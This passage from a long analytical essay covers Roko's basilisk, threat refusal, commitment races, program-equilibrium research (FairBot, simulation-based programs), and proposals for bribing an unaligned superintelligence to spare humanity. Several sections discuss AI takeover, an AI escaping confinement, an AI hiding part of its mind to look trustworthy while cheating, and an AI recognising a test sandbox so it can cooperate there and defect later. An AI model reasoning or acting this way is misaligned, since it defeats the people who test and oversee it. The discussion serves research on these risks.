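Roko's AI is closest to the mechanical blackmailer, since the AI would cause the harm itself. But the mechanical blackmailer has already started a program that she can't stop, so the agent knows that refusing will bring the harm. In Roko's story, nobody has started such a program, and the AI can still decide not to punish anyone.

### When refusing doesn't help

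Refusal protects an agent only if the threatener foresees it. Let p be the probability that an agent who would pay receives a threat, and r the probability that an agent who would refuse receives one. If the threatener always follows through, refusing is the better policy when

r / p < demand / harm.

In mechanical blackmail, the demand is a thousandth of the harm, so refusing is better only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a thousandth as often as payers. Soares and Fallenstein describe another case, in which a researcher demands $100 million to deactivate a virus that would otherwise cost the AI $150 million. In that case, refusing is better as long as refusers are threatened less than two-thirds as often as payers.

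Human blackmailers would rarely predict accurately enough to make refusing the better policy. If a blackmailer could tell payers from refusers as well as the strangers in the 1993 experiment could tell cooperators from defectors, she would threaten 89% of payers and 60% of refusers, so r/p would be about 0.67. Refusing would then be a terrible policy in mechanical blackmail and would roughly break even against the virus. She would also need a threat she could carry out with little harm to herself, or she would lose too much on the refusers.

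This also limits how much refusal can protect people from Roko's AI. Torture is vastly worse than having to help the AI, so a policy of refusing is better only if the AI would almost never punish those who refuse. Refusal alone can't guarantee that, so most of the reassurance has to come from the AI having no reason to punish.

A threatener may also choose one policy for a whole group instead of predicting each member's choice. Suppose it would punish everyone in a group of 1,000 who doesn't comply, and it gains 100 units from each person who complies and loses one unit for each person it punishes. The threatener comes out ahead even if only ten people comply, because it gains 1,000 units from them and loses 990 by punishing the rest. Those 990 people suffer although the threat never worked on them. A person's refusal therefore helps to protect the group only if enough others refuse too.

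It can be too late for a CDT agent to adopt a policy of refusal. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" case, the researcher with the virus has a copy of the AI's original source code, but the AI can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to use the virus. Rewriting itself to refuse would help, because the researcher could predict the change from the original code. But a CDT agent thinks its actions now can't affect what the researcher concludes from the old code. If the researcher is going to use the virus anyway, refusing would cost the agent $150 million, while paying would cost only $100 million. It might therefore spend up to $49 million to avoid being made immune to blackmail.

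An agent that refuses threats also needs a way to recognise them. Parfit's driver seems to be making an offer, because without him the man would be stranded anyway. If the driver had first disabled the man's car, he would be making a threat. Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI is harder to classify, because the creators of a copy would switch it off if it disobeyed, but it would not have existed without them. An agent may miss good bargains if it refuses too readily, or attract threats that look like offers if it refuses too seldom. A useful test is whether the other party would still do harm if it were sure that the agent would refuse. If so, refusing won't prevent the harm.

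### Commitment races

The threatener can also commit to a policy. Suppose the mechanical blackmailer can choose to start her program only against people who will pay or against everyone. The table gives the payoffs for each combination of her policy and the agent's.

| Blackmailer's policy | Agent pays (blackmailer, agent) | Agent refuses (blackmailer, agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten only those who will pay | +$1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |
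| Threaten everyone | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

If the agent has already committed to refusing and the blackmailer knows it, her best policy is to leave the agent alone. If she has already committed to threatening everyone and the agent knows it, the agent's best policy is to pay. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both commit before learning what the other has done, each loses $1,000,000.

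Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, named this problem the commitment race in 2019. He warned that agents who care about consequences want to commit as early as possible, and that commitments made too soon can be disastrous. An agent that first works out what the other side will do may discover that the other side has already committed, which gives it a reason to give in. Committing without thinking avoids this but risks locking the agent into something foolish, such as refusing a reasonable offer. Better prediction doesn't solve the problem, because even if both sides can foresee each other's policies, each still wants the other to adapt.

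It is hard to say who would commit first in Roko's case. People make their choices long before the AI exists, but the AI might settle on a policy by working out how they would have responded to it. The frightened user on LessWrong worried about having lost the chance to commit first by studying the argument too thoroughly before deciding to ignore it. This fear is misplaced if the AI punishes only where it predicts that threats work, because the threat has not worked on someone who thinks about it for years and still does nothing to help the AI. Whether someone studied the argument before deciding to ignore it would matter only if the AI had committed to punishing people who refuse, whether or not threats work on them, and the AI would need a reason to make that commitment.

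### Recent arguments about whether to worry

In the recent discussions, several people expected superintelligences to converge on a norm against extortion, even without communicating, because any of them might meet something stronger and would benefit from such a rule. They also argued that some superintelligences would care about humans and might offer worse terms to an AI that tortured people. The frightened user replied that humans don't extend their own rules to microbes or farm animals, and that superintelligences might likewise protect only those able to bargain with them. Neither side has much evidence. But to act on the threat, the user needs to know what a superintelligence would demand and whether it would follow through, while ignoring the threat doesn't require answering either question.

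They also disagreed about the probability. One sceptic listed several conditions that would all have to hold. Someone would need to have recorded enough of a person's brain, and the AI would need to find it worthwhile to simulate that person, prefer torturing the simulation to using it in other ways, and face no objection from another powerful AI. The sceptic put the chance at about one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100. The frightened user thought that responding to the basilisk almost certainly changed the chance of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000. Neither number came from a calculation, and the user's is ten million times the sceptic's middle estimate.

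Another participant pointed out that an AI with hostile values could hurt people just because it had the power, without any acausal reason. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone has heard of Roko's argument, and people who help build a superintelligence out of fear could make it worse. The same participant suggested that acausal threats could be studied without waiting for a superintelligence. Someone could try to write a utility-maximising program that gives in to such a threat, then check each step of its reasoning. Those steps would have to include explicit grounds for concluding that the threatener exists and for giving that possibility more weight than all the others.

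## Predicting programs by proof and by limited simulation, 2004 to 2026

Game theorists have studied games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then makes a move. Each program is therefore both a predictor and an agent whose choice the other program predicts. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard described such games in the 1980s. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

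The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma that the programs play only once. The table gives the payoffs, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second program cooperates | Second program defects |
|---|---|---|
| First program cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First program defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other program does, so a program gives up 1 by complying. The reward is the other program's cooperation, which is worth 2. Cooperating is therefore better if the sensitivity of the other program's move is above one half.

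### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program instead, Tennenholtz's program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch.

Similar programs can support unequal bargains. Tennenholtz proved that an equilibrium exists for any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what they could get if the others tried to minimize their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. One program could therefore always cooperate while the other defects 40% of the time, for payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4. The disadvantaged player would get at most 1 by submitting a different program, because the other program would then always defect.

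The weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that it rewards matching text instead of cooperation. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that it defects against a program that always cooperates, and even against a version of itself with an extra comment in the code. Two players who wrote the same idea in different programming languages would each get 1. A programmer could add a list of acceptable variants, but would have to work out beforehand which ones deserved cooperation.

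A program could instead run the other program and copy its move. If both players submit such a program, neither program halts. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, without any run producing a move to copy. Lewis and Richardson had raised the same difficulty in their reply to Scriven.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A program can sometimes predict what another will do without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs.

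Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that both would fail to find a proof and then defect. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and that all of them at first gave the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

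The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. In what follows, □P means "there is a proof of P". By the theorem, if the axioms prove "if □P, then P", they also prove P. So a consistent system can prove "if □P, then P" only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" sounds safe for a reliable system to assert about any statement.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof has five steps:

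1. Each program's code says that it cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. So if □A, then B, and if □B, then A.
2. Therefore, if □A and □B, then A and B are both true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get from it a proof of A and a proof of B. So if □(A and B), then □A and □B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give: if □(A and B), then A and B.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of "A and B". Both FairBots can find it, so both cooperate.

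The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. Suppose each program instead defected if it could prove that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", would then show that both defect.

If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, because the argument for cooperation depends only on what the code does. Unlike the move of Tennenholtz's program, FairBot's move depends on the other program's choice.

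A fault of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. It therefore avoids rewarding cooperation that it would have received anyway, which the predictor who offered $150 to 1,000 agents could not do.

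Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against an unconditional cooperator, which may seem unkind, using the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus in a sense "cooperated" by not mutating to make the person sicker, but nobody thinks the person should repay it by infecting their friends.

PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. For example, it would do badly against a program that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. More generally, whenever two programs of this kind behave differently, a third can reward one and punish the other.

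### Limiting the length of the proof

The FairBot in this argument can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. Two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough, though he did not calculate how large it has to be. If k is too small, they find no proof and defect.

Critch's theorem requires the search limit to grow fast enough relative to the length of the proofs involved. Writing the number k takes about log₂ k symbols, so a proof about programs with limit k must be at least roughly that long. The argument also uses proofs that other proofs exist, which may be longer than the originals. If they are longer only by a constant factor, as he expects for practical proof-checking software, any limit that eventually outgrows every multiple of log₂ k is enough. A limit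 of k characters easily meets this condition.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Each program must then search through longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. One choice that satisfies his conditions adds slightly more than 6ℓ² characters to the limit on proof length for an opponent whose code is ℓ symbols long, or about six million characters for a program of 1,000 symbols.

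Finding a proof can be far harder than checking one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 characters, so a program that tried them all could not finish in any practical amount of time. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the computations might be intractably long. But once someone has proved the general result for all large k, applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k. Doubling k adds one binary digit to the proof but squares the number of possible texts of the maximum length.

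The proof therefore establishes what the other FairBot will do without simulating its search step by step. So a perfectly accurate forecast doesn't always require a full simulation, at least when the agent is a program written to make such proofs possible. This doesn't contradict Lloyd's theorem, which rules out only a shortcut that works for every decider.

Critch sees a challenge to CDT in a case where two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same time. Neither printed move affects the other, so CDT seems to recommend printing "defect". But no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, so the payoff of 3 for doing that is unavailable. A defender of CDT can reply that submitting a program is a commitment made before the other program's forecast, so even a CDT player has a reason to submit FairBot.

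### Simulating with a chance of stopping

Another way to avoid the endless regress is to stop it at random. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. At every level, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and a 95% chance of simulating the other program. The average number of levels, including the first, is 1/0.05 = 20. About 36% of games go beyond 20 levels and about 0.6% go beyond 100, but the chain ends with probability 1. The last level cooperates and every level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

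If one player submits a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with it only 5% of the time, so the defector's average payoff is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10, instead of 2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. A program that defects with probability q gains q, but loses 2 × 0.95q because the other program cooperates less often.

The sensitivity of the program's move is 1 − ε, so cooperating is the better choice when (1 − ε) × R > c, where R is again the reward and c is the loss from complying. In this prisoner's dilemma, this holds for any ε below one half.

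| ε | Average levels if both players use the program | Sensitivity | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | more than about 1.01c |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | more than about 1.05c |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.80 | more than 1.25c |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.60 | more than about 1.67c |
| 0.998 | about 1 | 0.002 | more than 500c |

The last row is enough for the stakes in Newcomb's problem. A predictor could simulate one chooser in 500, fill the closed box for everyone else without checking, and still give an EDT agent a reason to leave the $1,000. This would save computing power but cost a lot of money, because the predictor would fill the closed box for nearly everyone who took both boxes.

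This method reduces how often the program simulates its opponent, but each simulation still runs all of the opponent's code. Its advantage over proof is that the program can run the code without analysing it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but anyone with the network and enough computing power can run it.

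*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) again uses Löb's theorem, this time to show that Oesterheld's program, which simulates its opponent, and FairBot, which looks for proofs, cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that Oesterheld's program always cooperates. If such a proof exists, then Oesterheld's program does always cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this implies that the proof exists. Players therefore don't have to agree on a method of prediction. Oesterheld discussed this compatibility again, along with whether the simulating programs are inefficient, in the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

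### Which outcomes simulation can support

One simulation is not always enough to deter an agent that chooses at random from being greedy. Cooper and colleagues give an example that resembles Parfit's hitchhiker. The first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player can then keep all $6 or return $4 and keep $2. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4. A second player who keeps all $6 with probability q then receives the money with probability 1 − q and, when it does, keeps 2 + 4q dollars on average. At q = 0.25, its expected payoff is 0.75 × $3 = $2.25, which is more than the $2 it would get by always returning the $4.

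The first player can prevent this by simulating twice, with independent random numbers, and sending the money only if the second player returns the $4 in both simulations. A second player who is greedy a quarter of the time then earns an average of 0.75² × $3, or about $1.69, and no other probability of greed earns more than $2. The second player therefore has no reason to be greedy, so two simulations are enough to support a fair exchange.

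With three players, Oesterheld's original method can run forever. If each program stops with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise simulates both others, the first program runs 1.9 simulations on average, those lead to 3.61 at the next level, and the average keeps growing. The chance that the process ever ends is only about 5.3%. In some games, a program can instead simulate one opponent chosen at random. That fails if it must punish whoever defected first, because the program it simulates may have defected only to punish the third player.

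Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number of levels. The program then controls the random numbers it gives to the programs it simulates, so that each has fewer levels left than the program simulating it. If all the programs have access to the same random sequence, they can support any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than the minimum the others could force on them.

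Without a shared sequence of random numbers, simulation can support fewer outcomes. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time. The other two programs detect this in at most three-quarters of their simulations, and they do so independently. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 13 the rest of the time. His overall average is (9/16 × 9) + (7/16 × 13) = 10.75, more than the 10 he would get if all cooperated. If the others punish him by defecting instead, he still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no programs that rely only on simulation can keep all three pirates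 cooperating.

Tennenholtz's theorem does allow this outcome, so programs that read the text can support bargains that programs limited to running each other cannot.

### When simulation costs money

The programs discussed so far read and simulate each other without losing any payoff. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn its move. They point out that the predictor in the literature on Newcomb's problem usually follows a fixed rule, whereas their simulator has its own interests and decides whether a prediction is worth the lost payoff.

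In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice can't check which instructions the AI has, so she declines. Bobble then shares enough of the code that she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI.

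The game now has an equilibrium in which both do better:

- Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating, or $150,000 by defecting if Alice doesn't check. The two are equally good for it if Alice skips the check one time in six.
- Checking costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 if Bobble has defected. Checking and trusting are equally good for her if Bobble defects 7% of the time.
- On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both got nothing before.

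Alice trusts a cooperating AI every time and a defecting one a sixth of the time, so the sensitivity of her trust is 5/6. If simulation cost $1,000 instead of $7,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time instead of 7%, but Alice would still check five times in six, because that frequency depends on Bobble's payoffs. Above $20,000, this equilibrium disappears, because Alice would do better to walk away. Even at $7,000, there is another equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without checking, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

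Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation always allows an outcome that is better for both players if the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the player being simulated. In other games, it can harm either player or both:

- If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the simulator. In a guessing game, for example, it reveals the number the other player has chosen.
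- If two partners keep their profits in an account and only one knows the password, cheap simulation would let the other partner discover it and steal the money. The partner with the password expects this and refuses to start the business, so both lose.
- A simulator can be worse off even if simulation is free and nobody forces it to simulate. In one game, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 in the original equilibrium. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the other player makes a more demanding move, expecting the simulator to adapt, and the payoffs are reversed.

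The simulator in the third case has the same weakness as the perfect predictor in Slepnev's number game.

The model assumes that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns, so it leaves out a blackmailer who commits to carrying out a threat even if doing so would also hurt him. The results are therefore little evidence of whether simulation would encourage threats. Kovařík and colleagues also warn that a company could supply fake code or change it afterwards, and that an AI might be able to tell a simulation from reality. If Bobble's AI could recognise the programmer's sandbox, it could cooperate there and defect when it had Alice's money, which would make the sensitivity zero however exact the simulation was.

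### Language models that write the programs

Researchers have begun to test whether AI language models can play games like these. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models played repeated games by writing programs that could read each other's code. The programs parsed an opponent's code and adapted their strategy to it. In a separate test, the researchers gave a population of models cooperative, deceptive or payoff-maximising objectives, and over time the population settled near program equilibria.

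This is evidence that models can write code whose behaviour depends on other code. It is weaker evidence that being readable makes models cooperate, because players of a repeated game can also reward and punish each other for what they did in earlier rounds. The programs were also readable in a way that the models are not. A program that parses its opponent's code can predict the opponent's next move, but not what code the opposing model will write in the following round.

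Cooper and colleagues suggest a more direct kind of game, in which people write prompts and a language model interprets them. A predictor could then run the same model on the same prompt, but could hardly prove what the model would do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which is about AI agents whose behaviour depends on each other's policies, still uses the FairBot proof to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That proof requires the opponent's code to have a precise logical meaning, which a prompt in ordinary English lacks.

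### What does not carry over to people

Barasz and colleagues think that people's ability to read each other, though sometimes impressive, is only very slightly like what their programs do. People have no source code to exchange, nor any other text that determines what they will choose, so they cannot prove what each other will do. Two people who each wait for proof of the other's cooperation will therefore keep waiting. They might settle for being fairly confident instead, but Löb's theorem is about proof, and Barasz and colleagues leave open what happens when agents reason with probabilities.

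Simulation doesn't carry over to people either. The first player in the money-doubling game can run the second player's program twice from the same starting point, but a person asked twice remembers the first time. The strangers in the 1993 experiment based their predictions only on a conversation, and those predictions had a sensitivity of about 0.29, compared with 0.95 for Oesterheld's program at ε = 0.05.

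People can still make their conduct depend on each other's by writing rules that others can inspect. Two countries could each pass a law that cuts tariffs as soon as the other has a matching law in force, but if each law could take effect only after the other had, neither ever would. Cooper and colleagues mention conditional commitments and transparent institutions as human cases that program games can model. Barasz and colleagues consider governments and companies a closer fit than individuals, but they don't think the theorems apply straightforwardly to these institutions. Officials have to interpret a law before acting on it, and a later government can repeal it.

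## Rewards from distant or future superintelligences, 2014 to 2026

Programs that can read each other's code have good evidence of what the other will do. Since 2014, several writers have asked whether an agent could also have reason to comply for a reward from someone it can never read, meet or hear from, such as a civilisation in the far future or a distant part of the universe. They often hope to give a superintelligence that doesn't care about people a reason to leave them alive.

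In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what he called anthropic capture. An AI that could take over the world might assign a substantial probability to being in a simulation whose makers are watching it. If it expects them to reward it for cooperating but not for taking over, it might cooperate. The simulators can observe what the AI does, but the AI has to predict what they want and whether they would reward it. The reward would be whatever serves the AI's goals, and Bostrom thought the effect would work best on an AI whose goals need only limited resources. Nelson's promise of 2007 relied on the same uncertainty about which world an AI is in, but anthropic capture doesn't require anyone to have made a promise, as long as the AI suspects that someone may be testing it.

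### Cooperation with distant strangers

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) proposed a kind of cooperation that relies on correlated decisions instead of tests. It begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can either add $2 to the payoff of everyone else or add $5 to their own. If all 20 are generous, each gets $38, and if all are selfish, each gets $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by being selfish than by being generous, so a CDT agent is selfish.

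The letter also tells the players that they think alike about problems of this kind. An EDT agent is generous if 19 × $2 × sensitivity > $5, where sensitivity is how much its generosity raises the probability that each of the other 19 players is generous. A sensitivity of about 0.13 is enough. Hofstadter called this way of cooperating superrationality.

Oesterheld considers a universe so large that it contains many civilisations that can never affect each other. Suppose one civilisation cares only about reducing suffering and has almost eliminated it. It can use its remaining resources to gain one more unit of what it values, or to create 100 units of value for distant beings who care about other things, for instance by founding a happy society that produces art and science. Elsewhere, a civilisation that cares about making its world interesting may have plenty of art and a lot of suffering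 that it could relieve with few resources. If the two reason alike, each one's generosity is evidence of the other's. When each gives up one unit to create 100 for the other, an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) has reason to be generous if its generosity raises the probability of the other's by only a little over 0.01.

A civilisation has to estimate what distant agents value, and Oesterheld thinks the study of biological and cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence about this. It does not have to predict what any particular agent will do or reward anyone for complying. The civilisations it helps do not need to be able to help it in return, because its generosity may be correlated with that of others who can. He concludes that all the participants should promote the same weighted sum of everyone's values.

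The argument requires agents with different values to make correlated decisions about whether to cooperate, and nobody has measured that correlation. In a very large universe, some agents elsewhere will reason about cooperation in much the same way as a generous civilisation does, but they may be a small share of those it would help, and helping the others brings it nothing in return.

### Why an AI would not pay its makers

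Some people hoped that a superintelligence following a theory like FDT would leave humanity a few stars. Nate Soares, who helped develop FDT, argued in 2022 that this hope rested on a misunderstanding of the theory. An FDT agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. If someone fills the closed box regardless of what they expect the agent to do, the agent takes both boxes.

Soares imagines that people have confined an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and that they offer to release it in return for half the universe. He expects such an AI to escape without their help, but sets that aside. In his example, they examine the AI and decide there is a 50% chance that it would keep the bargain. They release it because that chance gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than they expect to get from the next AI. An AI that was going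 to betray them would have looked the same to them, so they would have released that one too. The AI would therefore give up half the universe by keeping the bargain, even though doing so would not have affected whether it was released.

The AI has a reason to keep its side of the bargain only if the people's decision depends on what this particular AI would really do once it was far more intelligent than they are. The AI also has an incentive to look trustworthy without being so. Soares suggests that it could leave part of its mind too obscure for people to understand but clear to another superintelligence. It could then keep its bargains with those able to read that part and cheat everyone else. People who understood minds well enough to rule this out could probably build an AI that was good to them without a bargain.

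He also considered a plan to make the AI unsure whether it was in a simulation. People would persuade it to give them half the universe, then use part of that half to simulate it and reward the copies that agreed. The plan fails because people could reward the AI only with resources it had given them. If they returned 1% of the universe this way, the AI would end up with 51% by agreeing and 100% by refusing.

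### Ten planets for one

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes that the reward come instead from people in an imagined future who have built a superintelligence that shares their aims and settled much of the universe. They use a small part of the universe to simulate civilisations that are about to build a superintelligence. If a simulated AI with other aims takes over, they watch how it treats the simulated humans.

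To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. Before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. An AI that harms the humans, or starts testing whether its world is real, gets no planets and at best a computer to keep running on.

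An AI that takes over in the real world can't be sure that it isn't one of the simulated AIs. Let s be its credence that it is in such a simulation, and suppose that it values planets in proportion to their number. If its world is real, sparing the Earth costs it one planet. If its world is simulated, sparing the Earth earns it 10. Sparing the Earth is therefore better when

10 × s > 1 × (1 − s),

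which means that s must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. As in Dr. Evil's case, even a CDT agent can accept this calculation.

The scheme also meets Soares's condition, because the simulators run the AI and see what it does, so they don't have to read its mind. Matolcsi would deduct from the 10 planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would give it two planets for permanently leaving any human population alive and free, and up to 10 more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to.

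He warns that the reward would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. An AI with a chance of winning the whole universe would give up several planets to improve that chance slightly, so it might still use weapons of mass destruction. It might also dismiss the simulation as a fantasy, even if taking it seriously would serve its goals.

The simulations also raise a moral problem, since they might contain people who suffer. Matolcsi would prefer that the simulated humans have no experiences or are played by actors from outside the simulation. If neither is possible, he would give them a good afterlife. He can't avoid simulating an AI that may have experiences, because if simulated AIs never had them, an AI that did would know it wasn't simulated.

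### Whether successful civilisations could pay enough

An AI's credence that it is in a simulation should depend on how often civilisations like ours succeed. If a share p of them succeed and each of those runs N simulations, there are pN simulated takeovers for every 1 − p real ones, so

s = pN / (pN + 1 − p).

If half succeed and each runs two simulations, s is 2/3. If only 1% succeed, each needs to run 10 simulations to raise s just above 1/11, which takes 100 planets in total.

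Soares objected that the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all worlds. Such an AI compares what it gives up in the worlds where AIs take over with the total it receives in the worlds where they don't. The two calculations agree, however, because if each successful civilisation gives T planets in total, then T = 10N and both conditions reduce to p × T > 1 − p. Matolcsi accepted that only the total matters to such an AI. He kept the simulations because an AI that has only just taken over might reason like a CDT agent, and would then respond only to the possibility that it is simulated.

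The AI might also lose more than one planet by keeping Earth habitable, because it could start spreading through space sooner if it converted the whole Earth into factories. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would shrink the part of the universe it could reach by at most one part in 100 million. The table shows the amount each successful civilisation would have to exceed under each estimate, assuming that all the universes are the same size.

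| Share of civilisations that succeed | Planets to pay if sparing humanity costs one planet | Share of its universe to pay if sparing humanity costs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 99 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About a million | About 1% |
| 1 in a billion | About a billion | About 10 times all it has |

Soares thought the true share might be far smaller than any of these. He reasoned in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which chance events split the world into branches where different results occur. If success would take 75 independent coincidences, each with an even chance, then only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², succeeds. The successful branches would then struggle to buy even one star for the others with everything they had. (He had earlier put a star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe,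 which would move the limit to about 80 coincidences.)

A person can be 20% confident of success without 20% of branches succeeding. Perhaps nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail, and the person doesn't know which. An AI that has taken over would have strong evidence that nearly all fail.

Matolcsi replied that the relevant share is the share of all civilisations similar to ours, including branches that separated from us 200 years ago. A commenter called Ryan, who largely agreed with Matolcsi, argued that 75 coincidences was also hard to reconcile with Soares's own career in AI safety. If Soares's life's work lowers the risk of disaster by one in 10 billion, a few chance events could determine whether he loses a week of it to illness, which would change the risk by about one in 10 trillion. That change is billions of times larger than one in 4 × 10²², so chance must have more influence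 over the outcome than Soares allowed.

Soares answered that the figure of 75 expressed how much would have to be traded for a star, and was not his estimate of the odds. He guessed that if humanity is doomed, saving it now would take more than 75 coincidences, but probably fewer if they could begin 50 years ago, because small disturbances would have led to different people being born. People in branches that separated from ours recently remember us and want to save us, but they probably failed as we did. Success is more common in branches that separated long ago, but people there have many more doomed populations to consider.

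An AI that had taken over could also run simulations, as Dr. Evil could with his vats. It could reward copies of its younger self for ignoring the humans, which would make a young AI less confident that humans were simulating it. Matolcsi replied that the rewards, not the simulations, are what take up resources. Many people would give up several planets to save one Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up several to gain one, so it would find it hard to offer more than they do.

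### Whether the payers could find the right AI

Soares next objected that those offering the rewards wouldn't know what each AI wanted. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. A commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goals, which would allow about 10³⁰ different AIs, far too many for one civilisation to simulate and reward.

But no single civilisation has to reward them all. Each can randomly select which AIs to simulate, in proportion to how often they would arise. If an AI with a certain goal accounts for one takeover in 10³⁰, it also receives one reward in 10³⁰, so the rarity of its goal cancels out.

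Soares replied that this kind of sampling might be extremely difficult. He compared it to describing the molecules of a gas that was squeezed into the corner of a box long ago and has since spread out. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement, but hardly any such arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, the simulators might easily invent plausible AIs, but almost never one that really arises. They would then reward AIs that exist only in their simulations, and the real AIs could ignore the simulators.

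Matolcsi disagreed, arguing that a real AI also can't tell whether it arose naturally or was invented by the simulators, so it should still take the bet. He and Soares agreed to let judges decide, with $100 at stake, but Soares conceded while they were drafting their statements. Soares noted that the simulators could also watch for actual aliens about to release a dangerous AI and use that AI as their sample. Another commenter still thought an ideal reasoner could tell the difference, because almost none of the simulated worlds would match what it observed.

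After conceding, Soares argued that the proposal reduces to a simpler trade. Aliens willing to hide from an AI and reward it with two stars for sparing its makers could instead openly buy the makers for one star and give the makers the other to live on. The AI would need only a stored record of people's minds, which it might keep in case a buyer appeared. Soares thought this made the outcome look stranger and less comforting, since aliens might want to buy human minds for reasons of their own.

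### Telling a simulation from reality

Matolcsi's scheme works only if a young AI cannot tell which world it is in. Soares had argued in 2022 that an AI would recognise reality because reality contains much more computing power than any simulation people could run, and because it includes things that are hard to fake. For example, a stock market's reaction to a superintelligence's trades depends on millions of human brains.

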